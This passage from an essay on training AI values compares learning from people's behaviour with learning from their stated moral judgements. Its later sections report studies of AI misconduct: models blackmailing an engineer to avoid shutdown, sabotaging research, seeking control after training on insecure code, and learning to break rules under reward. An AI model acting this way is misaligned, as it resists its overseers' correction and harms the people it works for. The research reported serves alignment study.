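The mouse study did test whether individuals' judgements predicted their choices. One or two weeks before the laboratory session, the students read ten trolley-style dilemmas and rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one. In the group that only imagined the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of saying "yes" by 2.14, which would raise a 66% probability to about 81%. In the group that faced the cages, each point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 1.35, which would raise an 84% probability to about 88%. This smaller effect could easily be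 due to chance. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

That claim was too strong. Evans and Brandt pointed out in a commentary that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The published figures are compatible with a true multiplier of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice, a range that includes the 2.14 found for the imagined choice. Bostyn and Roets accept that the study had too few participants to settle this, though they still think the link with real behaviour is probably weaker.

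The students' earlier answers did predict how they experienced the choice. Those who approved more of sacrificing the one pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. A stated judgement may therefore help predict how people will feel about an act, even where it poorly predicts whether they will do it.

Later studies found more of a link between what people say is right and what they do. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants chose whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or direct it to a third. According to the paper, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

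In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) describes the results with mice as mixed and reports a test over a much longer period. Four to five years after answering hypothetical trolley questions, 301 participants decided which other people would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to always choose the smaller loss of money. When Dickinson counted only the cases where somebody would lose a bonus either way, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. The stakes were low, but any link lasting that long is still notable.

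### Conduct doesn't always predict conduct

One act can be a poor guide to the next, so these weak links are not enough reason for a designer to ignore what people say and record what they do instead. In the study with human volunteers, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that knowing the first decision "told us nothing" about the second.

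Two-thirds of people repeated their choice, but this can happen even when the two choices are unrelated. If the same option gets about 79% of the choices in each round, a person's two choices will match about two-thirds of the time by chance.

A program that learned only from the first round could have inferred how much people mind shocking one person compared with two. It would have missed that they also care about whose turn it is, because nobody had been shocked before that round. Adding data from the second round would help only if the program's description of each situation included who had already been shocked.

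Bénabou and colleagues gave 593 people 12 different tasks. People's choices in the trolley task were weakly correlated (0.16) with whether they would lie to trigger a donation to charity, and had no significant relationship with their choices in any of the other ten tasks. Generosity was much more consistent. How much people gave to charity in one game predicted what they did in all five of the other games that set their own interests against someone else's. This is mildly encouraging for the cooking study, since passing an onion and donating money are both choices of that kind. The weak correlation between the trolley and lying tasks suggests that how a person resolves one sacrificial dilemma may be a poor guide to how they would resolve another.

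### What a choice is evidence of

Researchers usually label the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", meaning that it aims at the best overall result, and the refusal "deontological", meaning that it follows a principle against doing harm. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue that researchers can't so easily infer people's reasoning from their choices. The labels are correct only if people reason in just these two ways, each way always leads to the matching choice, and nobody makes a mistake. If half the participants in an experiment choose to sacrifice the one person, the group may be evenly divided between two moral theories, or everyone may be guessing.

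Participants in the study with human volunteers gave reasons that contradict these assumptions. One left the shock with the pair because the two at least had each other, while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. That participant was weighing suffering but would count as deontological. Another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left it to fate, which is not really a principle against harm.

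The criticism applies to the measures of both judgement and action. A score from ten dilemmas and a single button press each reflect several motives, so the two might correlate weakly even in people who do exactly what they think is right. Poor measurement probably explains some of the apparent gap between judgement and action.

### Which side of the gap to train on

Behaviour may show what people care about once they understand their situation. The detailed versions of the shock experiment support this view, because people's answers moved closer to real behaviour as they learned more about the choice. Some participants also discovered in the second round that they wanted to share out the pain, which supports the same view. If this view is right, people's statements are poor forecasts, and a designer should prefer to train on behaviour. A designer who can only ask questions should at least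 describe the situation fully and let people work through it step by step.

The same behaviour may instead reflect only temptation, haste or cost. Participants in the real shock experiment paid an average of 37p a round when £1 would have stopped the shock. Inverse reinforcement learning could yield an estimate that sparing a stranger the full shock is worth less than £1 to them, and a machine that maximised the resulting reward might spend nothing. Yet each pound they gave up could have cost them as much as £10 in winnings. A machine doesn't need the money, so there is little reason for it to copy choices people make when tempted by money. There is also little reason for it to copy hasty decisions, such as those of the students with the mice, who had 20 seconds to decide. On this reading, the designer should train on judgements, and use behaviour to find out how hard people find it to live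 up to them.

Some psychologists accepted the results of the mouse study but argued that hypothetical dilemmas are still useful, because few people ever face such a decision while everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets agree that this makes the judgements worth studying. The judgements matter for machines too, because people will judge what a machine does whether or not they would have done the same.

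We can't tell from the size of the gap which reading is correct, but it would help to know whether people stood by their choices afterwards. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked participants how distressed and responsible they felt, but not whether they thought it had been right to keep the money. If most had said it was wrong, their judgement would be the better thing to teach a machine, whereas if most had said that sparing a stranger a mild shock wasn't worth giving up £20, it would be better to teach their conduct. Training data could include each act and the person's later judgement of it, although people who have just kept the money have a reason to excuse themselves.

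## Does either kind of data show what a machine ought to do?

A record of what people do or say does not by itself show that a machine ought to do the same. If the people who kept their money in the shock experiment later said that this was wrong, a designer would know more about what they value, but that would still be a fact about those people.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, raise this objection against learning values from data alone. They rely on what philosophers call the is-ought gap. If the premises of an argument only describe the world, the argument can't validly reach a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. In the kitchen, both of these arguments fail for that reason:

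| | From observed behaviour | From stated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Most cooks here pass onions to slower colleagues. | Most cooks here say it is right to pass onions to slower colleagues. |
| Conclusion | A kitchen robot here ought to pass onions. | A kitchen robot here ought to pass onions. |

The premise of the argument from stated judgements only reports what cooks say is right, so the word "right" in it doesn't make the argument stronger. If most cooks said it was right to give women the worst shifts, the same reasoning would imply that the robot ought to do so.

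Both arguments become valid if we add the premise that a machine ought to do what most people here do, or what most people here think right. No log or survey could establish such a premise, because it is normative. Kim and colleagues also think it is false, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Their earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), calls the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

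The data can still be useful despite this objection, but anyone who trains a machine on them relies on a further premise and should be ready to defend it. A more modest premise may be easy to defend. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. To justify this behaviour, we need only assume that a machine ought to follow a harmless custom that people rely on. The same wheelchair might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street, so the designers made an ethical decision when they chose where to train it.

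### Principles first, then data

Kim and colleagues propose that data should help designers apply ethical principles but should never be the source of those principles. The designer writes each of the machine's rules as an action plan, which states an action and the reasons for it. An ethical principle then yields a "test proposition" that must be true for the plan to be acceptable, and data about people help establish whether it is.

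One of their principles is generalisation. A plan passes only if the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way and those reasons would still hold. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on every trip because the siren gets it there sooner. If all ambulances did this, drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the reason would no longer hold. Whether drivers would do so is an empirical question that a survey could help answer.

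A cook who takes onions from a colleague's tray because it is quicker fails the same test. If everyone did it, cooks would guard their trays and taking onions would no longer be quicker. A cook who keeps his own onions passes, because everyone could do that. A duty to help would therefore have to come from another principle. Kim and colleagues also require a plan to produce at least as much total welfare as any permissible alternative. If passing an onion takes the faster cook 5 seconds and saves the slower one 15, and both value their time equally, this principle favours passing it. Researchers can measure these times from the log and use a survey to ask how much each cook minds waiting.

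The method makes clear what the data are for, but it depends on principles that philosophers dispute and that the three authors don't try to defend in detail. In one troubling example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. The authors conclude that the driver must brake, because not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, while the driver can believe it possible that the car behind will stop, even if this is improbable. By this reasoning, the driver would have to brake even if the person behind had a 99% chance of dying. Most people would probably want to take that risk into account.

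### Prejudice and the filter

A machine that learns from people's behaviour can learn prejudice, and so can a child. Skinner, Olson and Meltzoff reported in 2020 that children can pick up a bias about a group from adults' nonverbal signals. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries the same risk. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist and misogynistic language.

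Stated judgements can be prejudiced too, as Delphi's errors about poor and homeless people showed, but they may sometimes be less prejudiced than behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. A manager may sincerely condemn discrimination when surveyed but still rate women's applications lower, which would bias the hiring records.

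Oliveira and colleagues suggest filters as a safeguard, to block behaviour that is discriminatory or that violates the law or the principles of the society where the machine operates. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the standard, and the local law may be unjust. In the 1830s, delegates to a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A filter based on the resulting law would have allowed a machine to treat Black men as unfit to vote.

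The alternative is a standard that doesn't depend on local opinion. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable but point out that the machine's norms then come partly from its trainers, who should state and justify their principles. Even measuring prejudice requires such a standard. Jiang and colleagues could count Delphi's biased answers only because they assumed that every group should have every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

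Leaving something out of the data is also a way of filtering. The Moral Machine didn't vary the victims' race, so a car trained on its answers could not learn to discriminate by race directly. Kim and colleagues call this an ethical choice. It seems a good one, but the website did vary gender and social status, and we couldn't learn from people's answers why those should be included and race left out.

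A filter that examines one act at a time could also miss discrimination. Suppose cooks share 30% of their onions with colleagues from their own group and 10% with everyone else. No single act breaks a rule, because any cook may keep an onion. Someone can detect the prejudice only by comparing the two rates, which requires a record of who belongs to which group and a decision about how large a difference is acceptable.

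### Does Delphi describe or judge?

The Delphi researchers presented their system as a model of descriptive ethics, which predicts people's judgements without claiming that those judgements are correct. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to the first version of the Delphi paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that a system which answers "it's wrong" makes a normative claim whatever its builders intend. They noted that the Delphi researchers had written that their system could "reason about equity and inclusion".

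Part of this problem is wording. The researchers could have made Delphi give a descriptive answer, such as "Most of the crowdworkers we asked would call this rude", instead of "it's rude", and their website did warn people not to treat the output as advice. But the wording makes no difference once another program acts on the answer. Researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful actions, so its prediction of what people would condemn determines what the agent does. Talat and colleagues seem right about such uses.

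They also objected to turning conflicting opinions into a single verdict, because the result tends to reflect the majority view, which may be wrong. They gave the example of discrimination against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe support. A model trained on opinions there could learn to approve of it.

Talat and colleagues were also concerned about accountability. A crowdworker can defend a judgement about one situation, but has no control over how Delphi uses it to answer questions about other situations. Someone harmed by the answer would have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues think that societies improve their ethics through argument and dissent, as they did in abolishing slavery, and that a system which only summarises existing opinion gives dissenters no way to take part.

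### Rawls and working from both ends

Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by citing a "decision procedure for ethics" that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. In this procedure, a philosopher would present many situations to many people and look for patterns in their judgements, which would reveal the values behind them. Rawls never carried this out, and Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a large-scale version of it. They also argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values, although they accept that some value-laden choices were unavoidable.

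However, patterns in people's judgements can include shared prejudices. Rawls later argued that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", a method now called reflective equilibrium. People sometimes change a principle to fit a judgement, and sometimes give up a judgement that conflicts with a principle.

Suppose the cooks think they should help a colleague with a sprained ankle, but not one who is slow because he keeps chatting, and not a new colleague who is slow because she can't yet read the labels. They consider the principle "Help colleagues who are slow through no fault of their own". It fits their first two judgements but not the third. If they can't find a relevant difference between the injured colleague and the new one, they should probably change their minds about the new one. Later, on a night when stopping to help would ruin fifty dinners, they are confident that they shouldn't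 stop, so this time they add an exception to the principle.

Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi does only the bottom-up part of this. Delphi-Hybrid adds rules, but it doesn't revise a rule that keeps producing conclusions people reject.

Appealing to Rawls therefore means accepting that patterns in people's judgements are not enough, but it also gives those judgements a proper role in testing principles. If nearly everyone rejected the braking rule after careful thought, that would be a good reason to re-examine it, though not proof that it was wrong. Reflective equilibrium can't guarantee a correct answer, since people might make their prejudices consistent.

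### Would a larger crowd be right?

Perhaps a large crowd can be trusted where individuals can't. The Condorcet jury theorem is the main mathematical argument for this. Suppose a question has one correct answer out of two, and each voter independently has a probability $p$ of choosing it. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three voters judge independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is right with probability 0.648, so it does better than any one voter. The advantage grows with the number of voters, but if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger crowd does worse.

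| Number of voters | Majority is right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority is right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently, and a shared prejudice violates this condition. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of being right on two-thirds of questions, but only a 20% chance on the remaining third, where everyone has grown up with the same prejudice. Each person is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority vote of a very large group will be right on about two-thirds of the questions, and adding more voters will not improve this.

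In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) compare crowdsourced morality with face recognition. A program can learn from people's labels on clear photographs and then recognise the same faces in photographs too blurred for people to identify. Researchers can trust the program because they can check who was in the picture. They have no such check for a moral controversy, so they can't tell whether it resembles a blurred picture of a familiar face, which the program can identify, or a picture of a stranger, about whom it has learned nothing useful.

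Schuster and Kilov give the example of the preference for saving the young over the old, which most people might hold because their culture glorifies youth. They say that someone could reasonably think this preference is wrong, and that the size of the majority would not give that person a good reason to defer to it. They do not themselves say that the preference is wrong.

Talat and colleagues make a stronger claim. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues consider it a "category error" to treat morality the same way, because it has no single verifiable answer. The argument from numbers fails even on Schuster and Kilov's weaker view, though they may underrate the checks that exist. Researchers can test whether people keep a moral opinion after learning more facts, taking more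 time or imagining themselves as the victim. An opinion that survives these tests deserves more trust than a quick answer, even if nobody can prove it correct.

### When people have reason to accept a verdict

A decision may deserve acceptance even if it is not the best one. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. One is that the decision-maker probably knows better, which is why passengers accept a pilot's decision. The other is that the procedure was fair, which is why voters accept an election result even if they think the winner is a bad choice. Supporters of crowdsourcing usually give the second reason. Awad and colleagues, for example, presented the Moral Machine as a way for a community to decide what it believes is right.

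Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing differs too much from an election to have this authority. Suppose the public disagrees about whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people would debate a specific proposal and know what their votes meant. If they instead judged hundreds of imaginary patients, and a program learned a policy from their answers, nobody could debate the policy beforehand or tell how any one answer had affected it.

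This objection applies more to Delphi than to the voting system built from the Moral Machine's answers. Nobody can debate Delphi's 11 billion parameters, but the voting system's averaged model has only 23 weights, which a government could publish, explain and put to a referendum. The rule's authority would then come from the referendum rather than from the original answers.

Schuster and Kilov don't think the public needs to vote on everything. People generally accept decisions by public health officials and car designers because these decision-makers are overseen by elected governments and can give reasons that others can challenge. Schuster and Kilov suggest holding AI systems to the same two requirements. An AI system would also have to give its real reasons, not a plausible story made up afterwards.

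### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system with a particular job should follow the norms appropriate to that role, and that society should decide those norms collectively. They don't think a machine should simply satisfy people's preferences, because preferences change, conflict and sometimes come from oppressive surroundings.

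One proposal for a general assistant is to start from the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a person faces a hard choice, such as between two careers, the assistant helps them understand the options without steering them towards one. It also respects other people, so it may refuse a request to harm them.

The cooks may keep most of their onions and still agree that a kitchen robot should pass them, since the robot has no soup of its own to finish. Neither a record of what they do nor a survey about how cooks should behave would necessarily reveal this, so a designer would have to ask what the cooks expect of a robot in that job. Their answers would be evidence about a standard for the role, not a set of wishes for the machine to satisfy.

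Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that different AI systems could follow different norms, and that these norms should be based on agreement among people with diverging interests. This supplies the missing premise of the is-ought argument, which is roughly that a machine ought to follow the norms people have agreed on for its role. That premise is easier to defend than "A machine ought to do what most people do", because it gives those who must live with the machine a say in how it behaves.

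It still leaves open whose agreement counts. The owner and the manager might agree that the robot should report every cook who rests, and the cooks might have no say. Some roles may also be wrong in themselves. An assistant to a secret policeman would be a bad thing to build, however well it followed the norms of the job. *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk co-authored by Geoffrey Keeling, addresses the first problem by requiring that AI be justified to the people it affects and that its principles come from fair processes. But fairness is also a normative standard, which no dataset can supply.

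### Relativists and universalists

Some relativists would reject the search for a standard outside the community, because they hold that an action is right if it accords with the norms of the society in which it takes place. If that is true, data about a community's norms could show what a machine there ought to do. Oliveira and colleagues don't go this far, but they share one of the relativists' motives. Conduct that is acceptable in one culture may not be in another, and people find it hard to appreciate values different from their own, so a universal code written by a few engineers might impose the engineers' customs on everyone else.

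Differences between cultures don't establish relativism. Kim and colleagues describe places where drivers may push into moving traffic because others expect it and make room. Elsewhere, the same manoeuvre would be dangerous. A universal principle against endangering people permits the manoeuvre where other drivers expect it and forbids it where they don't, so a universalist can also want the machine to learn local customs.

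Relativism also has trouble with people who belong to several communities. A Roma family may live in a town where most people approve of discriminating against Roma, and the instruction to follow the community's norms doesn't settle whether the machine should follow the town's norms or the family's. Relativism also seems to imply that every reformer is wrong until the majority agrees. A relativist can reply that reformers often appeal to values their society already holds, such as equality, and ask it to apply them consistently. This describes many reforms well, but it means that a record of current practice is an incomplete guide even to the community's own values.

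Universalists can point to evidence that moral systems have a lot in common. Jiang and colleagues cite work in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy, and hope that AI systems can learn some moral universals. But even worldwide agreement is only a fact about what people believe, and people in many societies once accepted slavery. So a universalist needs an argument for each supposed universal, and should allow that it may be only a widespread custom.

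The dispute between relativists and universalists matters less for some norms than for others. Both can agree that a household robot should clean its wheels at the door in a town where people expect visitors to take off their shoes, because that expectation is most of the reason to do it. But if the townspeople also expect visitors of one ethnic group to wait outside, their expectation is not enough to justify a robot in keeping those visitors there.

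## Which kind of data shapes the values of today's language models?

Today's language models learn their values almost entirely from text, and very little of that text resembles the kitchen log. Developers usually train a model in several stages that use different kinds of data.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge collection of web pages, books and other text | Accounts of conduct mixed with verdicts on it |
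| Fine-tuning on example answers | Requests paired with good answers | Demonstrations |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with a choice of the better one | Judgements about behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Points for results, such as code that passes its tests | Rewards, which work like sanctions |
| Training on written principles | A document about how the model should behave, and material based on it | Explicit norms, often with reasons |

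Developers usually use written principles as part of the other stages. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for the character of its Claude models, and writes that the document's content directly shapes their behaviour. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Developers can have a model write articles about such principles, produce example answers that follow them, or grade other answers against them.

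The demonstrations also differ from the cook's. Another AI model often writes the example answers, so they may not reflect how any community behaves. They can contain moral judgements too. For example, a reply to someone who wonders whether to report a colleague demonstrates how an assistant gives advice, and may include the judgement that covering up a theft is wrong.

### Why text is a poor record of ordinary conduct

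People mostly write about what is unusual or disputed. Suppose cooks receive 100,000 requests for onions and refuse 2,000 of them. People later write accounts of one in every 1,000 granted requests and one in every 10 refusals. That makes 98 accounts of helping and 200 of refusing, so about two-thirds of the accounts describe refusals, even though cooks refused only 2% of the requests.

A model that treated these accounts as a record of what usually happens would conclude that cooks usually refuse. But people who write about a refusal tend to complain about it, so the text may convey the norm better than such a record would. Text is therefore a poor guide to how often people break a norm, but it better reflects what they condemn. It is weaker on norms that nobody disputes, such as saying good morning, because few people ask about them on forums.

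Writing about AI has the same bias. An AI that quietly does its job makes a dull story, and a lot of science fiction is about machines that turn on people.

### What stories about AI teach a model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing affects a model's own choices. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two versions received extra documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs behaved well or badly when a lot was at stake. The researchers then gave each model scenarios and had it choose between a good action and a bad one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to its own goals.

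| Text about AI in the training data | Bad action chosen, scenarios the extra documents covered | Bad action chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

After all four models went through the same later training, the one trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The extra documents also explained why the AI had avoided the bad action, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conduct from that of the reasons.

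OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging test on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers used about 340 million tokens of the same documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, and then trained the model on reasoning tasks. The documents still shifted answers to multiple-choice questions in the expected direction. But when the models worked as agents, those trained on documents about good AIs, on documents about bad AIs or on neither scored about the same on average. On one chat test, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result may not apply to a finished product, but it is a reason to doubt that such documents alone determine how a capable agent acts.

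### Example answers matter more than most ratings

Fine-tuning on example answers can change a model's opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the answers of small Llama and Qwen models to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They fine-tuned the models separately on two popular datasets, neither of which was designed to teach a view on immigration. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and Alpaca contains machine-generated instructions and answers. Training one Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead hardly changed its neutral share but made its answers more favourable to immigration.

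The next stage, preference training, usually changed these opinions less. In a common version, the program uses Jeon and colleagues' formula to infer a reward for each answer from people's choices. If both answers favour immigration and people choose the clearer one, the program learns to reward clarity but learns nothing about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which seems too strong, since one training method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, training on it could reshape the model's opinions, so the effect of preference training is limited mainly by which answers people get to compare.

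Even when two answers differ clearly, a choice between them doesn't show the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that several unrelated or even conflicting reasons could explain the same choice.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found more evidence that the early stages of training are important. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining and fine-tuning on examples scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The result surprised the researchers, who warn against assuming that it holds for other companies' models.

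### How training on bad code changed a model's wider values

A model can learn much more from demonstrations than the task they show. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with uncommented code that contained a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began to give malicious answers on other subjects, for example that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

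The examples contained no statement about right and wrong, so the model must have inferred its new attitude from conduct. Betley and colleagues think it picked up the apparent intention behind the answers. In a control version, where the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, training on the same code had no such effect. Similarly, children in the building-block game objected to the puppet's movements only if it had said that it was joining in.

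The model generalised as if the programmer were malicious, although careless programming would also have explained the flawed code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the source of this generalisation in a 14-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning the model on narrow bad data, Nadaf identified a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This suggests the bad examples strengthened a character the model could already represent.

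Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so blocking it isn't a practical cure. Nadaf also didn't find the expected contrast in this smaller model's answers. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The role of intention is therefore less certain than the original experiment suggested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of emergent misalignment is still contested. It reports that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

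Developers can't rely on deleting the bad examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. Google DeepMind also reports that filtering unwanted behaviour out of example answers often works surprisingly poorly. Adding good data also has limits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises experiments in which general tests no longer detected emergent misalignment after good data was added, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples.

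### Norm-following as pattern completion

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo and others, 2024) explains human norm-following in a way that fits these results. Leibo and others propose that people complete patterns, in effect asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. People learn these patterns from experience, and sanctions help to keep a group's patterns in place. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, assumes that people choose actions for their reward.

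A cook who thinks of himself as a good workmate sees a colleague at an empty pot and passes an onion, because that is how the pattern continues. He may have learned the pattern by watching others, or somebody may have told him the rule. The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which they follow without a stated rule. The same process can use both observed behaviour and stated rules.

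The theory would also explain why training a model on insecure code affects its answers about other subjects. If the examples change the model's answer to "what sort of assistant is this?", they also change how it completes many other patterns. But Leibo and others modelled people partly on language models, so the resemblance between the two is not independent evidence that people work this way. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any action completes some pattern, and even the cook who keeps his onions might be doing what a busy cook does.

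### Training on examples compared with training on reasons

Anthropic ran the closest modern test of examples against reasons. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of answers and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

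| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not misbehaving in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that more often explain the AI's ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The AI in the first two sets of examples behaved well every time, so the fall from 15% to 3% came from how it explained itself. To get these explanations, the researchers instructed the model to think carefully about honesty and rules, then removed the instruction before training. The advice set is even more striking because it showed the AI talking to a person with a problem rather than facing one itself, and contained only about 3 million tokens, a tenth as many as the examples of good conduct.

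Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can make it more thoughtful in other ways, so some of the gain may come from better answers in general. But the finding that thousands of correct demonstrations had so little effect is still important.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on articles about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but they don't claim it would survive training that rewarded cheating.

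Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that a stated reason can determine what a model learns from an example. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese preferences fit both values, just as a cook's behaviour can fit several rewards, and the documents determined which value the model learned.

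The same method reduced misconduct in dilemmas about self-preservation. Training on documents that explain the principles, and then on example answers, lowered the rate from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on either the documents or the examples alone left the rate much higher. However, with up to 80,000 examples that included the assistant's reasoning, fine-tuning without the documents eventually did about as well on one of the models.

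Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the principles, adding either an explanation of each rule or more detailed subrules to a set of five rules. Both additions reduced misconduct. With the rules alone, one model misinterpreted them to justify harm 20% of the time. This fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Companies differ in which approach they favour. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Claude's constitution relies more on explained values and judgement.

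### Evidence that reasons may do less

The content of a reason sometimes matters less than it appears to. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) taught a small model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box. Trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. The more effective sentence also stated a rule more than it gave a reason for one. In their more realistic test, on concern for animals, answers with explicit moral reasons did work better than answers with only practical ones.

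Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) gave the same five rules to copies of an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. One copy was given no reason for the rules, another was told they rested on the authority of the document, and a third was told they served American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All of them learned to do so, and the reason made little difference. This is a serious result for anyone who hopes that principles will withstand bad incentives. It is weaker evidence against explanations in general, because "this protects America's lead in AI" is a poor explanation of why one shouldn't hurt people.

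A second project at Google DeepMind suggests that documents and examples teach a model different things. The researchers tried to give Gemini 3 Flash traits such as standing by its views under pressure. Articles describing Gemini as having these traits were much better than example conversations at teaching the model to list them. But the early versions trained on articles didn't reliably show the traits in conversation, while those trained on examples showed them even in situations unlike the training data. The team had a strong model rewrite the examples to fit the desired traits, so they weren't simply records of behaviour either.

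Examples also caused problems. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team collected conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was reasonable, but the model learned from them to ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?" The examples didn't show when asking was unnecessary, and a written rule about when to ask would have made that clear.

### What models say and what they do

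A model's actions can be inconsistent with its judgements, as people's can. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked language models to state how far they agreed with a value in a given setting, and then to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The study covered 56 values, 12 countries and 11 social topics, with two actions for each combination, giving 14,784 actions in total. The models' choices often did not match their stated values, and the size of the gap varied considerably between models and settings.

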